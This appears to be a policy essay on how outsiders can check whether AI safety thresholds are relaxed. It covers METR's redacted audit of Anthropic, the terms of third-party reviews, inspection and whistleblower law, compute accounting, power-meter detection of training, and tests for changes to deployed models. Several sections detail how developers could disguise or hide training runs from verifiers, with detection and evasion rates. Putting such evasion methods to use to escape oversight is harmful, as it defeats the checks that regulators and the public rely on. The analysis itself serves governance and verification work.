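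In its public risk report of August 2026, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. METR could compare this with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low. However, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

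If there were a 90% chance that the estimate of 1.97 was within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high would lower this somewhat. The public statement may well have been true, but nobody could tell from it that the estimate was so close to 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

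None of this required Anthropic to change the threshold. A company can treat "a factor of 2" as met only when its best estimate passes 2, or as soon as there is a serious chance that the true figure has passed 2. The first standard lets it wait longer before adding safeguards. A company that switched to the first standard without telling anyone would have relaxed the threshold, and an outsider would need its internal estimates from before and after the switch to notice. There is no evidence that Anthropic made such a switch.

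METR also made its own estimate. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and compute, and forecasts for future models, but it could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it audited Anthropic's records and did not repeat Anthropic's tests.

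METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. The estimate from benchmarks alone was 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, which fall on both sides of the threshold of 2.

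Access to records of unreleased models mattered because, as thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up apart from one jump. The length of the audit also mattered, because METR changed its mind several times about what might slow further progress as it received more detail. A two-week audit could have reached a different conclusion.

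### The redactions and Anthropic's November statement

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

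Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, especially for evidence about what is causing the speed-up. But a company could give the same reason for removing embarrassing evidence, and readers couldn't tell the difference. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

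On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects enough acceleration.

The statement doesn't make clear whether the July or October models had already crossed the threshold. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it looked as though Anthropic had crossed it. If Anthropic already expected to reach a factor of 2 when it wrote the August report, it should have said then that it had met the threshold, but if it first expected this in November, its announcement was prompt. Dated copies of its internal forecasts would help an auditor tell which was the case.

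METR's report may have prompted the filing, but the timing is weak evidence of this because McCandlish had said on 5 November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

### Independence, payment and freedom to publish

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard fairly well. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it received free tokens (credit for using the company's models), which it used mostly to analyse data. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could do without the tokens.

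METR would find its access harder to replace than its funding. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings risks not being invited back, and no donor can replace that access. Experts cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. One remedy is for someone else to choose them. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't used it.

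The terms of recent reviews differ widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. By Goyal and colleagues' account, the outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was even narrower.

| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers could see | What the company controlled |
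|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, published 20 October | The internal version of the August risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and staff interviews | It could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto, but narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize publicly |
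| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on one chapter of the August report | A narrow set of material | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| Three researchers on the Hugging Face incident, six days at OpenAI | Material on seven agreed questions, without being able to query the main model involved | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |

A veto over publication can mislead the public even if the company uses it rarely. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three critical ones, readers would see seven favourable reviews and no sign of the others. Redactions are less harmful if the reviewer may disclose that text was removed, because readers then know something is missing.

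The embedded team has the best terms in the table, but the exclusion of model architecture could matter for compute thresholds. If that exclusion covers the number of parameters, METR couldn't check Anthropic's training compute with the formula 6 × P × D and would need the hardware records instead.

Companies can accept reports about themselves that they have no right to approve, as the four covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did. METR cautions that it didn't design this pilot to provide "robust accountability".

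### Legal powers to inspect

All the reviews in the table were voluntary, so a company could have refused or offered worse terms. The EU has gone furthest towards making inspection compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model if these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

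A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 91 covers any additional information needed to assess compliance, so the Commission could ask for all four kinds of record an auditor needs.

These powers are well suited to finding a breach by a provider, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the Commission has relaxed a rule, because the inspectors work for the Commission. Much of what they learn is also confidential.

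California doesn't require audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Under the final law, a large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but the developer's report on a new model can state that no outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

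Federal law doesn't require audits of frontier developers either. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give auditors a right to enter. Public reports from the Commerce Department's testing unit might have filled part of the gap, but officials halted them in June.

The most demanding federal proposal is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that deployed a model without joining would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't appear to have passed, and it will lapse when the new Congress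 begins in January 2027 unless it is enacted first.

A legal duty to commission audits can fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies. New York City has enforced a requirement for independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found published audits for only 18. Many of the others may have been complying, because the law gives employers considerable discretion over whether their tools are covered. The researchers couldn't tell from outside which employers had broken the law.

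### Whistleblowers and unwritten decisions

Some relaxations leave no written record for an auditor to check. A manager might tell a team in a meeting to stop running a test, or a senior lawyer at a regulator might tell colleagues not to bother with models below 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders will probably learn of such instructions only if someone who heard them tells them.

A well-known AI case concerned a deployment condition. In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 with users in India in late 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft disputed this at the time. Outsiders had no way to know that an approval was missing until an insider spoke, about a year and a half later.

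SB 53 has protected some insiders since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, and it may not use a contract to prevent such disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

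Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

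SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes contractors who run safety tests and might exclude engineers who track training compute. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations to the government, but unlike SB 53, it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper, as Kokotajlo did.

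The larger problem for detecting relaxations is that SB 53 mainly protects reports of violations, and a company may lawfully loosen its own framework. Suppose a developer's leaders agree orally on 1 March to drop outside testing. The company has 30 days to publish a material modification, so an employee who reports the change on 10 March may have no violation to point to and would have to argue that the change was dangerous. If the company still hasn't published it by 1 April, that failure would itself be a violation, and the employee would have a much stronger claim to protection. The protection therefore works best against relaxations that a company keeps secret for more than a month.

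SB 53 covers only developers' staff, so government employees who learn of a relaxation must rely on other laws. Most US federal employees can report illegality, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to public safety, but they can't lawfully give classified information to the press. An NSA official who thought the agency had set the secret threshold for frontier models too high would have to go to an inspector general or to Congress.

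The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and independent contractors across the United States. It doesn't appear to have become law. EU law is broader in some respects. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and covers contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

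Employees' reports to California's Attorney General are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor or other agencies, and from 1 January 2027 it must publish an anonymized annual summary of them. If the first summary shows that 15 employees reported violations and the office has taken no action under SB 53, legislators could ask why. The reports might have been weak, or the office might have privately decided to enforce the law less strictly than its text allows.

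## Verifying that training compute stays within a declared limit

Auditors and whistleblowers depend on written records and what people are willing to say. But training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which an inspector can count and measure without relying on either. Limits on compute are therefore probably the easiest AI limits to check physically. Such checks could show that a developer exceeded a compute threshold, but they could show that a regulator had relaxed one only if someone other than the regulator received the results.

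### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means explaining so many of a data centre's chip-hours that too few remain for an undeclared training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outlined the method, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out many of the details. Both reports concern treaties between rival governments, but a national regulator could follow the same four steps:

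1. Register the chips. The operator declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors count them, and security cameras help to show that none have left.
2. Declare the workloads. The operator lists every large job, such as a training run, and supplies the code, the data and saved copies of the model. A secure facility can hold this material so that the verifier can test it without taking it away.
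3. Re-run a sample. The verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared work and checks that the results match.
4. Add up the chip-hours. The verifier subtracts the work it has confirmed from the total and sees what remains.

Cloud providers already have much of the data for the last step. They record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a provider could estimate each customer's compute from chips, running time and speed, then check the sum against the chip-hours it billed.

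Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips accounts for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Running finished models for users | 120 | Re-run a sample of requests |
| One declared training run | 60 | Re-run parts of the training |
| Smaller experiments | 25 | Re-run a sample |
| Idle or under repair | 6 | Compare with electricity use |
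| Unexplained | 5 | None |

If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. The declared training run therefore took 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold but under California's. The unexplained chip-hours could have supplied another 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which isn't enough for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP.

### How large a gap is tolerable

At the same speed, the whole data centre produces

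100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

If 10% of this is unexplained, the operator could hide 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in 289 days. The largest gap a verifier can tolerate follows from the same figures:

tolerable gap = threshold ÷ (daily compute × days between inspections)

| Days between inspections | Tolerable gap for 10^25 FLOP | Tolerable gap for 10^26 FLOP |
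|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.6% | 96% |
| 90 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 365 | 0.8% | 7.9% |

For an operator with a million such chips, each of these gaps would be ten times smaller. The EU threshold is therefore much harder to verify than California's at a large data centre, and it gets harder as data centres grow.

The figures in the table apply only if a hidden run has to finish between two inspections. But a developer can save a partly trained model and continue training it later, so 5 million unexplained chip-hours in each of two consecutive quarters would together be enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier should carry unexplained hours forward for as long as a hidden run would be worth continuing.

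In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that, at the present pace of progress, training runs are worthwhile only up to about four and a half months, because a developer that waited for better chips and methods could overtake a longer run. Over this period, the tolerable gap for 10^25 FLOP is about 2.1%. If a treaty slowed AI progress, runs of about two years would become worthwhile by Rahman's estimate, and the gap would shrink to about 0.4%.

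### Errors in the accounts

Keeping the gap this small is hard because the amount of compute a chip performs in an hour varies. Baker and colleagues note that AI chips may run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have optimized it.

If the verifier assumes that the chips in the example achieve 40% of their peak speed, but they actually achieve 50%, the declared work needs only four-fifths of the chip-hours the verifier allows. The remaining fifth could produce 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 10^25 in about 12 days, without leaving a gap in the accounts.

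To be safe, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that declared work ran very efficiently, but an honest operator with less efficient software then couldn't account for all its chip-hours. They propose estimating the best speed achievable in practice and helping operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. They still expect this kind of accounting to suit situations where a small undeclared share of compute isn't a major concern. This makes it a better fit for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^25.

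### Re-running part of the work

Adding up declared chip-hours is only useful if the declarations are true. To check a declared training run, the verifier uses checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that the developer saves during training. The verifier picks a random pair of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result is close to the later one.

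The arithmetic is the same as when an auditor samples records. Suppose the 60-million-chip-hour run in the example has 5,000 segments between checkpoints, and 3% of them are false. Re-running 99 random segments gives the verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The re-runs take about 1.2 million chip-hours, or ten days on a separate cluster of 5,000 similar chips.

A match doesn't prove that the developer trained the model in the declared way, since someone might construct false records that pass. Baker and colleagues therefore add other tests, such as requiring the developer to use verifiably random starting values and data order. Researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments, and nobody has shown that they rule out every false record.

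A re-run can also differ slightly from an accurate record, because the same calculation can give different results on different chips, or even on the same chip. In some experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of a false record. The verifier would have to allow for this variation, ideally after measuring it on the same type of chip.

The separate cluster is another obstacle, because the developer must trust it not to leak its model and the verifier must trust it to run the tests faithfully. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They add that better access, such as physical inspection, can often make up for missing technology. A domestic regulator with legal powers to enter a data centre might therefore need simpler arrangements than two rival states.

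### Other checks on a declared data centre

Several other checks could support the accounts, but few of them are ready for use.

| Check | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour records | How much chip time each customer used | Cloud providers already keep them |
| Partial re-running | Whether declared work really took place | Limited experiments |
| Connection limits | That separate groups of chips could not efficiently train one large model | Proposed, probably with minor changes to existing equipment |
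| Hardware-signed records | What a chip was doing | Some AI chips have the basic features, but probably not securely enough |
| Traffic recording | What data entered and left a cluster | A design, with no hardware demonstration |
| Power sensor on one chip | Whether the chip is training a model | Tests on a single real chip |
| Power meter for a whole facility | Whether a large training run is under way | Tests on simulated data |

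Connection limits rely on the fact that chips training one model together must keep exchanging large amounts of data, while chips answering users mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside.

Suppose each of these chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. The group needs to send out only about one megabyte a second. At that speed, sharing one full 200-gigabyte update for a model with 100 billion parameters would take more than two days, and training takes many thousands of updates. The verifier could enforce this bandwidth limit without seeing any code. But methods for training over slow connections keep improving, so a limit that works today might need tightening later.

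Signed records would come from the chips themselves. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could log the chip's activity and sign each entry with a secret key inside the chip, so that the verifier could detect a forged record. However, the operator has the chip in its building and may have years to extract the key.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand tampering by a determined state. Replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding a separate secure processor to existing chips would be cheaper. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be ready for this use in under two years, but as of October 2026, tamper-resistant monitoring of this kind still did not exist.

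*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. A device on each cable would send only hashes of the data to the verifier, while the operator kept the data itself. Months later, the verifier could pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

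The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Simple optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the hashes are genuine.

Recording traffic would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the cluster, but it wouldn't directly reveal the training. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, up to 40 megabits a second could leave a 200,000-chip cluster unnoticed, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Better methods for reproducing a model's outputs exactly would reduce that rate considerably. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, a small sum for a technology that treaties might depend on.

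### Measuring the power of a single chip

A verifier can measure electricity with its own equipment, so it doesn't have to trust the operator's chips or software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 language models, or did other work. Their detector distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

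They then tried four ways of disguising training. A detector that had not been trained on a given disguise caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of them and 48–88% for the fourth. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28–69%.

Earlier researchers got similar accuracy from the power and temperature readings that chips report through their own software, but the operator controls that software and could falsify the readings.

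Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that fits compute accounting even better. It learned only what the declared work looks like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of hidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

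That is an excellent result for one chip, but 100,000 chips with the same false alarm rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, but a verifier would still have to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that a corrupted recording could make the detector miss hidden training without raising false alarms on normal work. A verifier should therefore witness the recording, spread it over several days and regularly test the detector with known training runs. Kimpson's tests used one small model, and a commercial data centre would have many more kinds of work to record.

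### The October 2026 power-metering study

A sensor on every chip would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether one power meter for a whole facility could reveal a large training run.

Power draw during a large training run usually rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. Running models for users produces no such steady cycle, because the mix of requests keeps changing. The training cycle's frequency drifts as parts of the system slow down, so a search for one exact frequency can miss it.

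The researchers used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second stands out.
3. Find the path from frame to frame with the strongest total signal, after subtracting a penalty for every change of frequency.
4. Report training if the average score is above a limit that only 1% of simulated facilities without a large training run exceed.

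In one example, a facility running models for users scored 0.73, and the limit was about 0.91.

| Simulated test | Training detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide, five minutes of readings | At least 96% | 1% per five-minute window |
| Best-hidden runs, five minutes of readings | As little as 27% | 1% per five-minute window |
| Best-hidden runs, one day of readings | At least 87% | 0.1% per run |

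The first result requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately.

The study tried eight ways of disguising training, most of which barely worked. Even among the best-hidden runs, the test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, because weak evidence from many five-minute windows added up. Most of the remaining 13% would probably have gone undetected indefinitely.

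Disguising training this well did not slow the chips down, but it made the training less effective. In small experiments, disguised training needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. The disguise that worked best added 93%, and tuning the training for it reduced the extra compute only to 81%.

Because disguised training needs extra compute, the power meter and the compute accounts are more effective together than apart. With a 10% gap in the accounts, an operator could hide 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. To get an equally good model from disguised training, the operator would need 1.93 × 10^25 FLOP and about 56 days, which gives the verifier more time to detect the training. But the experiments trained a model with only 30 million parameters on one chip, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

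The study's main weakness is that all its power readings were simulated. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, such as a drop of about 30% in power while chips exchange results, but the part for running models was not checked against real readings. The false-alarm rates are therefore less certain than the detection rates, and a verifier would need to measure false-alarm rates at each real facility. The study also didn't model large energy stores that smooth out a facility's power draw. If an operator has installed such a store, a verifier might need a second meter closer to the chips.

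### What an alarm would mean

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% matters if a verifier monitors many facilities. Suppose it runs a new test at each of 100 facilities every day for a year, and one in 1,000 of those tests takes place during a well-hidden training run. It would get about 32 correct alarms and 36 false ones. An alarm would therefore justify asking the operator for an explanation, but it would be weak grounds for a fine.

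Other work can have a similar rhythm, including some large jobs that run a finished model on a batch of data. A chip's power-control system can also produce a rhythm. The verifier could keep a list of known causes at each facility.

A more basic problem for a compute threshold is that a verifier can't tell from the rhythm how large a training run is. If a developer declared a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but continued it to 2 × 10^25, the meter would correctly detect training throughout. The verifier would still need the accounts to know when the run should have ended and which chips it used.

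Total electricity use might seem to provide the missing figure, but the energy needed for one operation varies a good deal with the type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived the most hidden work that a reading of total energy could fail to rule out:

most hidden work = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ least energy per hidden operation

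The operator also can't hide more work than the chips have time for. The researchers used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to put this limit at 116% of the cluster's declared capacity in the worst case. The limit can exceed 100% because some types of work run faster than the declared type. They also found a schedule that hid at least 41% of capacity. If the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

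The 100,000 chips in the example would have a combined peak of about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day if they were H100s. If the A100 percentages also apply to them, an operator that hid 41% of capacity would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. An operator that hid 5.9% would need about 20 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 200 days to reach 10^26. Total energy is therefore a useful check on the accounts for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but even under the tightest restrictions it is too imprecise for the EU's threshold of 10^25 unless inspections are very frequent.

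### Undeclared and scattered sites

These checks cover only data centres that the verifier knows about, so a developer could pass all of them and still train a model elsewhere.

A single site large enough for frontier training is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and space, which satellite images and power grid records can reveal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that infrared images can show its heat. This evidence shows that a data centre exists but not what it is doing, and many data centres have nothing to do with AI.

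Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start at the factories and follow the chips to their owners. This would miss chips sold before tracking began, but Baker and colleagues think that verifiers could locate many of these retroactively and then check random samples.

Training spread over many small sites is harder to detect. Rahman simulated runs in which every site stayed below the strictest proposed registration limit, equivalent to 16 H100 chips. He estimated that the hardware would cost tens of millions of dollars for a run of 10^25 FLOP and several billion for 10^26. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the largest published run of this kind that he cites, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If they are roughly right, a well-funded developer could afford to evade the EU's 10^25 threshold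 this way, but evading California's 10^26 threshold would be a huge project.

The registration limit determines which clusters must be reported. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. That limit leaves out nearly all clusters, but a limit of 16 chips would cover many universities and ordinary businesses. Rahman suggests also counting memory, because chips with a lot of memory are especially useful for training spread across separate sites. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half.

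One assessment rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programmes also score well against private developers, because running hundreds of sites takes many people, any of whom could report it. Monitoring internet traffic scores poorly against both. Short-notice inspections could also help, since evidence from one site may lead to others. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 nuclear inspections a year under a treaty that took effect in 2011.

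### Who receives the results

Like the Commission's inspections under the AI Act, these checks do little to expose a relaxed threshold if only the regulator sees the results. A regulator that has privately decided to act only above 10^26 FLOP can receive an accurate report of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP run and do nothing.

Confidentiality technology could make a changed limit harder to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest that a secure facility could test a developer's records and release only limited information, such as whether the developer complied. This protects trade secrets, but outsiders who see only "compliant" couldn't tell if someone had raised the limit in the test from 10^25 to 10^26. The facility should therefore always release the limit it applied along with the result. It could also publish a hash of the testing program so that outsiders could tell if anyone had altered it.

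There are several possible recipients besides the regulator:

- Another government would have a strong reason to object if a relaxation helped its rivals' companies. But it might prefer to relax its own limit in return, and developers would worry about espionage.
- An international body could compare countries. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies agreements among many states and the United States and Soviet Union checked each other directly.
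- A legislative committee could compare the results with the law it had passed, although a majority that supported the regulator might not want to publish an embarrassing answer.
- An independent auditor, chosen by neither the developer nor the regulator, could see detailed accounts and report only whether the regulator had applied the published limit.

Hashes of the developer's files would be fairly safe to share with all four recipients, but they would still need a right to have a secure facility test the files themselves.

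A regulator could publish totals without revealing how anyone trained a model. For example, it could report each quarter that the data centres it verifies had completed six training runs above 10^25 FLOP, that two of the resulting models were subject to the legal duties, and that 2% of chip-hours were unexplained. It should also explain why the other four models were not subject to those duties. These totals would be much more reliable than outside estimates of compute, which can be wrong by a factor of several for a single model.

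A quarterly total could still reveal commercially sensitive information if only one developer was training at that scale. The regulator could delay publication by six months or combine several quarters. It could not reasonably cite commercial sensitivity to withhold the figures from every other recipient, such as a committee or auditor. At least one of these recipients also needs the right to announce that the limit in use differs from the published one, because otherwise the people relying on the published limit would not learn of the difference from them.

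## Testing whether a deployed model or its safeguards have changed

Inspecting a data centre requires the owner's consent or legal authority, but anyone with an account can query a commercial model. An outsider can give a model the same prompts in March and again in June, then compare the answers. This detects changes fairly well, but it is harder to show that a safeguard got weaker, and the comparison is poor evidence that anyone relaxed a rule.

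### The two-sample test

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two sets of answers will differ even if nothing has changed. A two-sample test measures the distance between the sets and compares it with the distance that chance alone would produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the version that later studies use as their benchmark. An auditor can apply it to two dates as follows:

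1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt at each date, with up to 50 tokens per answer.
3. Score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the dates:

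distance = average similarity within March + average similarity within June − 2 × average similarity between March and June

5. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times to see what chance gives.

Suppose two March answers match at 12 positions on average, two June answers also match at 12, and a March answer matches a June answer at only 10. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. If only three of the 1,000 random splits of the pooled answers give a distance of 4 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between March and June.

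In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test also usually detected fine-tuning on 1,000 code examples, even though its prompts had nothing to do with code. This is useful to an auditor, who won't know what a developer changed.

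Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint is one model offered through one provider's interface. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some of these answers differed about as much as a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

### Partial substitution and honest differences

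A provider might swap the model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when 20% of answers came from a quantized version, the two-sample test flagged the swap only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. The paper also found that honest providers can look suspicious. With randomness turned off, several providers' answers to 100 questions never exactly matched those from the same model on the researchers' own machines.

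*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts for a common shift and counts the answers that still look very unlikely. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 cases tested.

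In one of the other settings, the method detected nothing when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which is probably the closest of the 16 to a quiet update. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so the method can't test closed models like GPT or Claude, whose developers wrote most of the relevant safety frameworks.

### Watching a closed model over time

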